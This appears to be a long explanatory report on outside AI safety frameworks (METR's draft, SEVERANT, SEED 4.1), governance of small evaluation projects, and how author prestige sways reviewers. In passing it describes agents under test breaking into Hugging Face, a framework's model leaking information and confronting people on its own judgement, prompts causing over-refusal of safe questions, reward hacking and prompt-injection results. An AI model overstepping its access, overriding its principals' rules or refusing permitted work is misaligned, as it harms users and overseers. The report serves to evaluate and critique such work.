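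METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a good model of an honest outside draft. METR wrote it from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, mainly followed the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, and released it into the public domain, so a company can copy it without asking permission. METR warns at the start that the text may not fully comply with the Code and doesn't necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework.

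The section on cyberattacks contains most of the eight elements. A model reaches the risk tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must protect its weights well enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing them. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for abuse, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company doesn't proceed, and restricts, withdraws or recalls a model already on the market.

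METR left blanks in its framework for what it couldn't know, so a company that copies it can see which decisions it still has to make. Square brackets mark the jobs that the company has to assign, with suggestions such as the head of research for the risk owner. The forecast of when the company's models will reach the next cyber tier has dots in place of the probability and the number of months. The tier for harmful manipulation is also empty, with a note that a developer should define a measurable one. METR warns that the listed safeguards may not be enough for their tiers and that benchmark scores don't map clearly onto real-world harm.

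The draft has two weak points. First, METR requires at least one risk tier above what the company's models can already do. When METR wrote the text, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were already treating those models as possibly past the biological threshold, as a precaution. These companies would need a higher tier, which METR mentions but doesn't write. Second, METR removed a "SAMPLE" watermark from the August version to make it easier to read. Since the text uses "we" for the hypothetical developer throughout, a single page now looks like a real company's promise. A line at the top of every page marking the text as a sample would fix this.

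### SEVERANT

SEVERANT is a proposed design for an AI system. Evangale Jooste, a self-taught researcher in Cape Town, works on it alone and posted it on Manifund, a site where people seek donations for their projects. In the first listing, from 2026, Jooste asks for up to $320,000 to develop a seven-layer system. One layer, called L6, holds fixed ethical rules and doesn't learn. Jooste plans to store these rules in memory that nobody can rewrite and to keep L6 active while the other layers train, so that safety comes from the system's structure instead of its training.

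The listing reports a working prototype, a knowledge base of 3.9 million entries, and 21 rules verified in Lean 4, software that checks mathematical proofs. It also reports that L6 passed all 19 tests in an "adversarial suite". The documentation is public.

These claims could all be true without making the system safe. Lean can prove that a conclusion follows from the definitions people give it, but not that a trained network will recognise the situations to which the rules apply. If a rule forbids endangering human life, the system still has to work out from messy input whether an action does so, and an attacker would target that step. Verification of this kind is a serious research field with large gaps. The first guiding question in the *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* from ARIA, a British public funding agency, is how to expand the types of systems that researchers can formally model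 and write safety specifications for.

The first budget sets aside $115,000 for patents, trademarks and lawyers and $16,000 for computing, but has no line for an outside test. It lists only running out of money and a technical problem in building the knowledge base as ways the project could fail, and doesn't include failure of the safety layer.

Jooste is much more candid in a later listing, again titled *SEVERANT*. The main safety claim is now that two reasoning layers construct the safety verdict independently, so compromising one can't produce a false verdict. Jooste reports that the design passes 41 scenarios, but adds that they were self-written and so don't amount to independent red teaming. Jooste also states that nobody outside has formally reviewed the work and that several proofs remain open. The system exists as a specification and has yet to be trained. Jooste says it would count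 against the central claim if outside attackers defeated the independence of the two layers. Few of the company test reports that Stein-Perlman criticised include anything comparable.

Two layers that learn from the same data may make the same mistake on the same input, much as LLM judges from different companies share errors. An attacker who finds such an input doesn't have to compromise either layer. A small experiment could test this before anyone builds the full system, by training a modest model with and without the safety layer on the same data and then paying someone to try to fool each version.

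### SEED 4.1

SEED 4.1 is a 9,917-character text that works as a system prompt, so anyone can try it. *1.75% ASR On HarmBench achievable with a zeroshot context injection* (jfdom, 2025) describes it as a framework based on the structure of the Lord's Prayer and the phrase "I AM THAT I AM" from Exodus. The theory is that a model which puts truth above its goals no longer has a foundation for harmful behaviour, and that a prompt can bring this about without retraining.

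The test ran 400 prompts from *HarmBench* (2024), a public collection of 510 harmful behaviours, on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small downloadable model. The counts below are calculated from the post's percentages.

| Type of request | Prompts | Harmful answers without SEED | Harmful answers with SEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | 110 | 0 |
| Contextual | 100 | 85 | 7 |
| Copyright | 100 | 21 | 0 |
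| All | 400 | 216 (54%) | 7 (1.75%) |

According to the post, the grading uses HarmBench's official classifier, and the public repository contains the framework, prompts, scripts and data. Many professional projects release less. The post calls the result an extraordinary claim and invites readers to attack it and publish any failures. LessWrong's automatic screening rejected the post, and nobody commented on it there.

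A fall from 216 harmful answers to 7 is much too large to be chance. If the published data match the post, the prompt had an effect, but the experiment can't show why harmful answers fell. The model may have refused more requests of every kind, or responded to the long religious text instead of answering the questions.

There is good evidence that safety prompts can cause needless refusals. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The researchers tested an earlier version of the same Mistral model with and without an ordinary guardrail prompt. The prompt reduced unsafe answers, but full refusals of safe questions rose from 2 to 24 out of 250, and partial refusals from 2 to 23. The researchers labelled every answer by hand because refusals take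 many forms.

Four tests would settle most of the doubt about either project.

| Test | SEED 4.1 so far | SEVERANT so far | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated baseline | Done, but without an ordinary safety prompt for comparison | Waiting for a trained system | An ordinary prompt, or the same system without its safety layer, does as well |
| Harmless requests | No result; the author lists effects on other abilities as untested | No result | Many more refusals of safe questions |
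| Attacks adapted to the defence | The author lists these as untested | Planned for the trained system | Harmful answers return to near the baseline |
| Replication by someone else | Invited; apparently none published | No formal outside review | Another team can't reproduce the effect |

For SEED, the baseline should include a text that matches the prompt's length and tone but omits the principle that is supposed to lower the rate. If that text lowers the rate just as much, the theory is wrong, even though the prompt is useful.

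The test of adapted attacks matters most to anyone who wants to rely on the prompt. *HarmBench* treats rewording a request as part of an attack, separate from the list of behaviours, and jfdom's post describes no attack method beyond that list. The 1.75% therefore seems to be a rate for fairly direct requests. Someone who had read SEED might argue to the model that truth obliges it to answer in full, and nobody has reported how often that argument works.

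Running the 400 prompts takes an estimated six to eight hours on one graphics card, according to the post. A second person could therefore add comparison prompts and the XSTest questions in a few days, and would spend most of that time labelling.

### How the common faults show

Invented vocabulary is the easiest fault to spot. *Complete Elimination of Instrumental Self-Preservation* (Fortin-Dominguez and Fortin-Dominguez), a companion paper on an earlier-numbered version of the framework, uses the symbol Φ_κ for a model's distance from its "Foundation", with zero as perfect alignment. This number is part of the "telemetry" that the model produces about itself. jfdom reports that 98.75% of SEED 4.1's answers carried complete telemetry and calls this full observability. The figure shows only that the model produced the required telemetry, because a model can reach an answer some other way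 and then write a tidy account of its principles. A reader can test any new term by asking how two strangers could measure it and get the same number.

A threshold without a consequence is harder to notice, because the number looks rigorous. The companion paper describes a "violation register", a permanent log of the model's failures. But a prompt can't store anything after a conversation ends, and the paper's description doesn't identify anyone who reads the register or has to act on an entry. A reader can test a framework by looking for a sentence that specifies who must do what when a threshold is crossed. Companies fail this test too, as xAI did when it released a coding model with a dishonesty rate far above the company's own limit.

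Some authors let an AI model help write a framework and then help judge it. The companion paper to one such framework credits an "AI Research Entity" called Gabriel with the concept and part of the data analysis and manuscript. Its main reported result is that no model under the framework did harm to avoid being shut down in 4,312 test cases. An automatic classifier had flagged 158 of the outputs as harmful, but the authors reclassified all of them as principled acts. They conclude that human reviewers need to understand the framework to grade it properly, which would leave the grading to people who already accept it. If the 158 count as harmful, the framework reduced harm to 3.7%, against a baseline of 22%, but did not eliminate it. That would still be a large improvement, provided the same people had reviewed the baseline answers in the same way.

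In SEVERANT's first listing, Jooste uses Claude to validate entries in the knowledge base. This is a reasonable way to save labour if people check a sample, but the listing gives no error rate.

Claims that go beyond the tests often appear in titles and comparison tables. SEED 4.1's result comes from one small model, but the post's table compares it with typical harm reductions for whole families of training methods, such as 40–60% for learning from human feedback. The post cites no source for these figures, and the text above the table gives 60–70% for the same methods. A claim that fits the evidence would be "on 400 requests to one small model, this prompt reduced harmful answers from 216 to 7".

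Other errors can be found by checking the numbers. The SEED 4.1 post reports seven harmful answers but gives a rate of 0% for each of HarmBench's seven categories of harm. The companion paper gives a total sample size of 4,312, but its samples for the three models (1,440, 1,440 and 432) add up to 3,312. The two frameworks, numbered 4.1 and 2.6, have the same stated length of 9,917 characters, so they may be one text under two numbers. Anyone replicating the work has to find out which text the authors tested.

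### What can happen to people who adopt one

The most serious danger is false assurance. A small company might install SEED 4.1, read that it removes 97% of harm, and switch off a content filter that had been blocking most of the harmful output. There seem to be no documented cases of this with SEED or SEVERANT, but few organisations would announce such a mistake, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

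Frameworks also go out of date while copies of them remain in use. METR based the first version of its example, published in April 2025, on a draft of the EU Code, and replaced it in August after the final Code appeared. METR links to the old version and labels it as older, but a copy downloaded in May has no such label. There is no record of anyone relying on the April text by mistake. An author can reduce the risk by putting an expiry date and the names of the covered models on the first page.

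A reader may also mistake a private proposal for official guidance. *Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis*, which proposes a safety architecture for advanced models, appears on Futurium, a site on the European Commission's domain. A busy manager who saw the link could easily take the proposal for Commission policy, though nothing suggests that anyone has.

Prompts and code carry a more direct risk, because they change how a system behaves. The best-documented example comes from a developer, Meta, whose researchers recommended a system prompt for Llama 2. With that prompt, the model fully refused 38% of the safe questions in XSTest, against 14% without it. The researchers withdrew the prompt after criticism from Röttger's team and others, but a business that had already copied it into a product would have kept the extra refusals until someone noticed.

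An outsider's prompt can also conflict with the adopter's rules. In the companion paper, the "Foundation" overrides goals and constraints, and a company's instructions to its chatbot might well count as constraints. The paper describes the 158 flagged outputs as violations such as confronting people or disclosing information to protect others. An AI office assistant that leaks a confidential file is a problem for its owner even if it can give a moral reason.

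There are no known reports of malicious code in either project, and no sign that the authors intend harm. Adopters should still read every line of a prompt, run unfamiliar scripts on a machine that holds no passwords or customer data, and keep their existing safeguards. They should also test the framework on a few hundred of their own ordinary requests before users see it.

### What outsiders' frameworks can contribute

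Outsiders can work on risks that companies have little reason to study, and can publish without waiting for a committee. Röttger and colleagues released the first version of XSTest in August 2023, a month after Llama 2, when few researchers were measuring needless refusals. Besides the change at Meta, there was one at Mistral. The team sent Mistral examples of unsafe answers from its model, and soon afterwards the company stated that the model was intentionally unmoderated and created the guardrailed alternative. *CourtGuard* (2026), a later paper on adapting safety rules, still uses XSTest to check for over-refusal. XSTest is a set of test questions written by a small university team, so its success only indirectly supports the idea that a single author can write a whole framework.

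Institutions do adopt ideas from outside frameworks. In its example, METR refers companies that need a way to judge their overall risk to the risk tolerance in Campos and colleagues' paper. But METR took one idea from a longer text, and there seems to be no documented case of an institution adopting a single author's entire framework. Reviewers can check one threshold and its test much faster than a seven-layer architecture. Jooste, who asks for outside reviewers more than for money, would probably find them sooner with a small working demonstration of the two independent layers than with the full specification.

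## Running a small project: money, conflicts of interest, corrections and succession

A company's safety framework needs a named person who decides what happens when a model crosses a threshold. A project of one or two people needs the same for its own document. Before publishing, the authors should decide:

- who may change the document
- who reviews it
- who pays for the work
- which interests the authors declare
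- how they correct errors
- how they number versions
- who takes over if they stop

A corrections rule is much easier to write early. If the authors write it after a company has complained about a figure, the company will suspect that they wrote it to win the argument.

### What each source of money encourages

| Source | Main pressure on the authors | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | To publish before the money runs out, or to stop without warning | Set a budget and an end date at the start |
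| Small grant | To promise more than the grant pays for | Apply for one piece of work that the grant can finish |
| Large philanthropic grant | To study the funder's preferred risks and report successes | Publish the amount, the purpose and the original plan |
| API credits from a developer | To avoid findings that might cost the next batch | Pay for the core test another way |
| Paid work for developers | To keep the client | Refuse any fee that depends on the result, and name the clients |
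| Investment or sales | To find problems that the project's own product solves | Declare the product beside the findings |

Funders often give grants for work on a particular subject. In 2026 Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations from entrepreneurs, described a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI for tests of AI manipulation and a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force on the same subject. Founders Pledge credited FAR.AI's earlier work with getting Google to reduce harmful answers from Gemini. The claim may well be right, but funders like to have successes to show, and a project that finds nothing alarming may have more trouble getting its grant renewed.

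A good way to disclose grants is to list each one. In *Funders*, the research nonprofit Epoch AI gives the date and amount of each large donation it has received, and often the purpose. For example, it lists $600,000 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for computing. The list starts at $70,000. A two-person project should start much lower, because $2,000 may be half its budget.

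Some evaluators think developers should pay for evaluations. Apollo Research generally charges them market rates. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses fees that depend on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes staff from evaluations where they have a financial interest. These rules are sensible, but the last is hard for a small project to copy, because if one of two authors steps aside, the other has nobody to check the work.

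Rules about individual contracts don't remove an assessor's wish to be hired again. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud there. They propose that each AI company pay perhaps 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million, into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors.

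The AI Safety Fund, which developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023, is a smaller fund of this kind. It has over $10 million, and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than 100 proposals for one round of grants. Pooling money reduces the power of any one company, but it helps less with a scorecard that criticises all the contributors.

### When the money is too small for the work

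Coordinal Research tried to build a platform on which AI agents would run safety experiments for human researchers. Its early grant applications failed. In 2025 an investor put in $125,000 in return for future shares. Computing and contractors required more than half of the money, and the rest would have covered two salaries in the San Francisco Bay Area for at most six months. The founder was also spending personal savings, at one stage about $5,000 a month. Coefficient Giving later turned down a proposed $1 million budget for a year's work, citing too little research experience, and the founder wound the project down in 2026.

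Coordinal's founder concluded that a grant too small for the work may do more harm than good, because people keep trying but can't finish. This is one person's judgement about one failure, and the details suggest scope mattered as much as money. Coordinal's best result was a large improvement in its agents' scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. That took about a month and $30,000 of computing, which the original investment could have covered. The founder regretted not doing it six to ten months earlier. The platform took far more work, and the friend who tried it couldn't work out the interface.

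Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test needs $3,000 in API fees and 200 hours of work. A $5,000 grant leaves $10 an hour for the work, which may be acceptable to someone with another income who wants to run the test anyway. If the author has also promised a public platform that takes 2,000 hours, the same grant leaves about $1 an hour. The author should drop the platform or decline the grant.

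Coordinal's founder found that private investors in AI safety start-ups mostly wanted security products, and that a project had to give up much of its safety purpose to attract substantial investment.

### METR takes no fees but accepts free computing

METR has far more money than a small project and has used it to avoid being paid by AI companies. METR's *Updates* reports that the nonprofit raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR names many of its donors and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies.

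This last rule used to be looser. When Barnes was raising money for METR, which she founded, she wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from some of these employees. METR excluded senior decision-makers and kept such donations below half of its funding. A project that tightens a rule should keep the old one on record with its dates, because readers may want to know who gave money under it.

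METR's investigation of OpenAI in summer 2026 is a good test of what refusing payment achieves. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from the nonprofit Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free API credits.

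Credits are safer than a fee because nobody can pay a salary with them. But few small groups could have bought that much analysis, and METR also needed OpenAI's transcripts and unusually high usage limits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and suggested edits. METR admits in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions.

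This admission is the best evidence that an unpaid evaluator can still feel pressure, since METR had nothing to gain by making it. Readers can't tell which sentences the pressure affected. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and argued that the law should force companies that won't grant full access and editorial independence to submit to investigations of serious incidents.

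METR states on the cover of its report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Even a small project that shows a draft to a company can easily put a similar sentence at the top.

### Gray Swan's public tracker and private customers

Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. The tracker compares AI models on 17 safety benchmarks. Gray Swan (2026) says that it funds these public evaluations itself, has full editorial control and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. AI labs also pay the company to test models privately, and it sells protection against attacks. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes AI models as well as chips.

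The company funds the tracker itself, so no single lab can pay for a particular rating. But it earns money from labs and from businesses worried about attacks, which gives it reasons both to please the labs and to make their models look vulnerable.

There is some evidence that Gray Swan publishes bad results for a partner, Nvidia. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on TechCrunch's reporting, says that an Nvidia model was the most vulnerable to prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads. The Nvidia model scored 94.3%, against 2.3% for the best model. But Gray Swan lists this test separately from the 12 it built with Nvidia, so the result can't show whether Nvidia influenced those 12.

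OpenAI's position is more awkward because Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined its board in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task. Nothing suggests that Kolter's appointment affected the result, and Gray Swan has released its results for others to examine. But the launch announcement leaves out the appointment and the names of the labs that pay Gray Swan, which readers would reasonably want next to the ranking.

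### Conflicts that remain without an affiliation

An author with no ties to a developer may still hope to get a job there or at an evaluator that works with it. Coordinal's founder discussed the RE-Bench results with METR, then applied for a job there and did not pass the work trial. This was proper, but an author whose report might help them get a job should disclose that.

Someone who sells chatbot audits has the opposite incentive, because alarming findings bring in customers. Their declaration should include the name of the service and roughly how much of their income it provides.

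Past jobs can leave financial and legal ties. Barnes sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work. When she left OpenAI, she had also signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which is a promise not to criticise the company. Lawyers later told her the agreement was probably unenforceable. An author in this position should still declare the clause, because even a doubtful legal threat can make people cautious.

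Beliefs are harder to declare. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* points out that some of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and often treats AI as a grave risk. METR is open about its view that humanity could lose control of AI. A belief like this may lead a project to study some dangers and never consider others. A reviewer who doesn't share the belief can help, especially if the authors ask for comments on the plan before they have results.

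Friends inside a company can explain its products, but talking to outsiders may be risky for them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputed this. An author can disclose that a friend works at the company without naming the friend, and should not use anything the friend had no right to share.

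Declaring a conflict of interest helps readers decide what to check, but it doesn't remove the bias. The project also has to publish its data and scoring rules so that readers can do the checking.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Publication can bring legal costs even when the findings are sound. In July 2023 X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the company's social network, X. The company alleged that the group had broken X's terms of service by collecting posts and had used another organisation's login to access data held by an analytics company. It also blamed the group's reports for large losses of advertising. The group said the company was trying to silence its critics.

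In March 2024 a federal judge, Charles Breyer, dismissed the case and concluded that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. The judge relied partly on California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts quickly throw out suits aimed at speech on public issues, but some states have no such law. X had not sued for defamation, so the case was largely about how the group got its data. Authors should therefore record how they obtained everything they use.

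A small project can also become involved in someone else's lawsuit. In 2025, while defending a suit by Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to several nonprofits that had criticised its plans to restructure. One was The Midas Project, a small watchdog group. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted to know about the group's funding and everyone it had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. He denied that Musk had funded the group.

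Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas by saying that several groups had joined the campaign against the restructuring after Musk sued, and that OpenAI had good reason to ask who was funding them. That explains the questions about money, but it is a much less convincing reason to ask for conversations with journalists.

The Midas Project was never a party to the case. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another nonprofit that received a subpoena, said that his group had objected in writing and that OpenAI had not replied. Even a demand that is never enforced takes time and may require a lawyer. Johnston later said that insurers had refused to cover his group. Authors should find out before publishing who could advise them, keep their funding records in order, and never delete files after a legal demand arrives.

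### Corrections and version numbers

A correction should be visible to people who read the original. METR's description of its work used to list finding new cybersecurity exploits as something AI might one day do. METR removed the item and added a footnote explaining that AI systems can now do this. A footnote is enough for a change this small, but if a headline figure changes, the notice belongs at the top.

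Version numbers should show whether the conclusion has changed. Suppose version 1.0 of a report records 20 harmful answers to 400 requests. As in the earlier worked calculation, this leaves it unclear whether the true rate is below 5%. A reader then finds that three of the 20 answers were refusals. The count falls to 17 and the 95% interval becomes 2.7–6.7%. It is still unclear whether the rate is below 5%, so the authors publish the correction as version 1.1 rather than 2.0.

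If ten of the 20 were refusals, the interval would be 1.4–4.5%. The rate now appears to be below 5%, so the authors publish version 2.0 and tell everyone they know relied on the first version. Each entry in the change log should give the date, the old and new figures, the reason for the change, and the name of the person who found the mistake, if they agree to be named.

Projects whose results change often especially need a dated log of models and scores. The day the Frontier Hazard Tracker launched, Gray Swan gave 0.7% as the lowest reward-hacking rate and listed GPT-6 Astra among the best models. iAfrica reported a lowest rate of 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference may come from a late update or a simple error, and a dated log would show which.

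A project may also have to correct what other people say about it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude did not amount to audits, because METR had too little access and no right to disclose its findings. Small projects should publish a similar correction if a company or journalist describes a weekend's testing as an independent audit.

Authors should report their own security failures too. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and that attackers had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A thief with a stolen key could spend a small project's testing budget overnight, so the project should set a spending limit on every key.

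### Handing the project to someone else

AI Lab Watch had no successor when its author stopped. The same could happen to better-established projects. The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety's *About the Institute* describes an organisation, begun in 2017, that still relies on its two founders for its direction and public positions. Both have senior jobs elsewhere, and the Institute presents no permanent roster and no plan for replacing the founders. It publishes its software and frameworks under open licences, so other people could continue the work without asking permission, but they would need the founders' help to take over the name and website.

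METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, which announced in September 2023 that its evaluation team would leave. The team became a separate nonprofit with a new name that December. In April 2024 Emma Abele became executive director and Barnes moved to head of research, although Barnes has since returned to lead METR. Old links to the team's website still lead to METR's current pages.

Sean McGregor developed the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, launched it in 2020. It later passed to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit that exists to run the database and has its own board. The board can appoint new people, an arrangement that a single founder's website lacks.

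A project run by two people needs a third person rather than a board. That person should have access to the website, the data and the change log, and should agree to post a notice if the authors disappear. They should also have a separate login so that the authors never have to share passwords.

### A governance statement for a two-person project

The project, people and funder in this example are invented.

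**Dose Check: governance statement, version 1.0, 7 December 2026**

*Mara Lind and Joseph Okoro test how three commercial chatbots answer questions about medicine doses. None of the three companies employs, pays or endorses us.*

| Decision | Our rule |
|---|---|
| Changes | Both of us must approve every change. The change log records who proposed it. |
| Review | Helen Sato, a hospital pharmacist, reviews the plan and grades 200 answers without seeing which chatbot wrote them. We pay her $2,500. She is a friend of Mara's. |
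| Money | We have $5,400: $2,400 from our savings and $3,000 from the Eastvale Fund, which asked for a test of health advice. We spend $1,900 on API fees, $2,500 on review and $200 on hosting, and keep $800 in reserve. We accept no credits or fees from AI companies. |
| Interests | Mara applied for a job at one of the three companies in 2025 and may apply again. Joseph trains clinic staff to use chatbots, which provides about a fifth of his income. Both of us support stricter rules for medical AI. Neither of us owns shares in the companies, except through pension funds, or has signed an agreement with them beyond the ordinary terms of use. |
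| Companies' comments | Each company gets the draft ten working days before publication and may point out errors. We publish its reply if it agrees. No company can approve or remove text. |
| Errors | We answer reports of errors within five working days and decide within 20. If we disagree with the person reporting one, we publish both views and Helen's opinion. |
| Versions | A change that leaves the conclusions alone adds 0.1. A changed conclusion or a new round of tests gets a new whole number. Old versions stay online with a link to the latest. |
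| Records | We keep all prompts, answers and grades for five years. We have no legal insurance. A lawyer has agreed to give us one hour of free advice if we receive a legal demand. |
| Succession | Joseph's former colleague Priya Nair has her own login to the website and archive. If we post nothing for six months, she marks the project as inactive. Anyone may reuse our data and text with credit, but needs our permission to use the name. |
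| Expiry | These results cover the versions we tested in November 2026. After 31 May 2027, treat them as history. |

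## How work by unknown authors is screened and believed

Screening by a forum or preprint server may determine whether anyone sees a document at all. Many readers then decide from the author's name whether to read as far as the governance statement, and even a careful statement helps only those who read it. The best evidence on the effect of names comes from academic peer review, where experimenters can show different reviewers the same paper and vary what each is told about its author.

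### What a famous name does to a reviewer

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment that WSDM, a computer science conference on web search, ran on its own reviewers. The reviewers were split at random into one group that could see the authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review) and one that could not (double-blind review). Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group.

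The researchers used the double-blind scores to measure each paper's quality. Among reviewers who saw names, having a famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a favourable review by 1.63, compared with an equally good paper without one. The multiplier was 1.58 for a top university and 2.10 for a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook). If a paper otherwise had a 30% chance of a favourable review, a famous author would raise that to 41%, and a top company to 47%.

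These estimates are probably somewhat too high. The scores of two double-blind reviewers of the same paper correlated at only 0.38, so they are a rough measure of quality. If famous authors write better papers in ways that two reviewers can miss, the estimates wrongly include that difference in the effect of the author's name.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using a single finance paper. It was written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university who had 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. In the cleanest part of the experiment, the invitation named neither author, and the manuscript named Smith, Inoua or nobody.

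| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name even rated the paper's conclusions as better supported by the data.

The experiment used only one manuscript, whose authors differed extremely in fame. It is stronger evidence that fame helps than that obscurity hurts, because the result for Inoua depended on when reviewers learned his name. Reviewers who agreed to review the paper after an invitation that named him were milder, and his disadvantage compared with full anonymity was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained.

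In 1982 Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and low-status affiliations. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts that only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed, and that the journals rejected eight of the nine articles that went through review. The test can't show how much the names and affiliations mattered, because Peters and Ceci resubmitted nothing under the original names. The journals might have rejected many of the articles under those names too.

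In an experiment at an economics journal, Rebecca Blank assigned 1,498 submissions to either single-blind or double-blind review. According to Tomkins and colleagues, authors outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were. These authors may have included staff of well-known companies and public bodies, so the result may not apply to people with no institution.

### Newer studies and AI reviewers

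Research since 2025 mostly finds smaller effects. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Tim Pleskac and colleagues compared the two kinds of review on 530 conference submissions. Reviewers who saw names favoured senior coauthors, but also first authors who were still PhD students. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, partly because reviewing is so noisy. Showing names did not make the ratings reliable or accurate enough to justify the risk of favouritism.

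*Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR, a large AI conference with double-blind review. Reviewers could find out who had written a paper if its authors had already posted it online. Ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions whether or not a paper was already online, but slightly faster if it was. From the least to the most prestigious institutions, the extra rise was 0.06 to 0.19 points on a 0-to-10 scale. It was largest for borderline papers, where a small change can decide acceptance. Authors choose whether to post early, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

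The same team then gave 600 of the papers to five AI models and varied only the description of the author. Changing "a less established researcher" to a senior one with over 100,000 citations raised the average rating from four of the five models by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

Other tests of AI reviewers disagree about whether an author's prestige matters. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, attached invented authors to ten real papers and collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. The model rated the quality of papers lower when their authors were listed at two little-known public universities than when they were listed at Harvard and Stanford, though the effects on rejection were small and mostly fragile. But in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), prestige made no significant difference to two downloadable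 models. One gave anonymous papers an average score of 7.43, papers with prestigious authors 7.44 and papers with low-prestige authors 7.38.

Anyone who uses a model to screen submissions can easily remove the names first. This may not remove all of a known author's advantage, because GPT-4o-mini correctly guessed who wrote six of the ten papers in Howell's study before the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts.

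### When an affiliation is a reasonable signal

An author's affiliation is useful when readers can't check a claim. Most readers can't tell whether a model's laboratory instructions would work, for example, and a biosecurity group with a long record is more likely to be right about this than an unknown author. An institution also has a reputation to lose and will probably still be there to correct a mistake. Someone with 40 documents and one afternoon can reasonably use affiliation to decide which to read first.

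An author's reputation is a poor signal of a paper's quality when reviewers can judge the evidence directly. The reviewers in the Nobel experiment could read the whole paper, so they had little reason to infer its quality from Smith's career. Their editor also knew who had written it. If reviewers raise their scores because of a name and the editor then gives that name extra weight, the name is counted twice.

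Affiliation also misleads when it belongs to another field, or when the institution has an interest in the result, as a rival developer does.

### What cheap text did to screening

A coherent 30-page framework used to be another sign that its writer understood the subject. It took weeks to write, and people who didn't understand the subject usually gave up or made obvious mistakes. Now a language model can produce one in minutes, with defined terms, numbered layers and a table of thresholds.

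In an invented example, a moderator receives 100 frameworks, ten of them from people who understand the subject. If eight of those ten are polished, and so are nine of the other 90, a polished framework has a 47% chance of coming from someone who understands the subject. If nine of the ten and 81 of the 90 are polished, the chance falls to 10%, the same as for a framework picked at random. Real moderators lose information in the same way when polish becomes common among people who don't understand the subject, even though the good authors write as well as before.

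The effort has shifted from writers to readers. Moderators of the Effective Altruism Forum describe seeing many posts that look worth reading but turn out to contain a few bullet points' worth of ideas, or none. A reader can spend an hour discovering this about a text that took five minutes to generate.

LessWrong once tried to restore the effort that writing took before AI. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* set a rule of thumb that people who used AI for writing should spend at least one minute on every 50 words, or 100 minutes for a 5,000-word framework. But moderators can't see how long an author spent.

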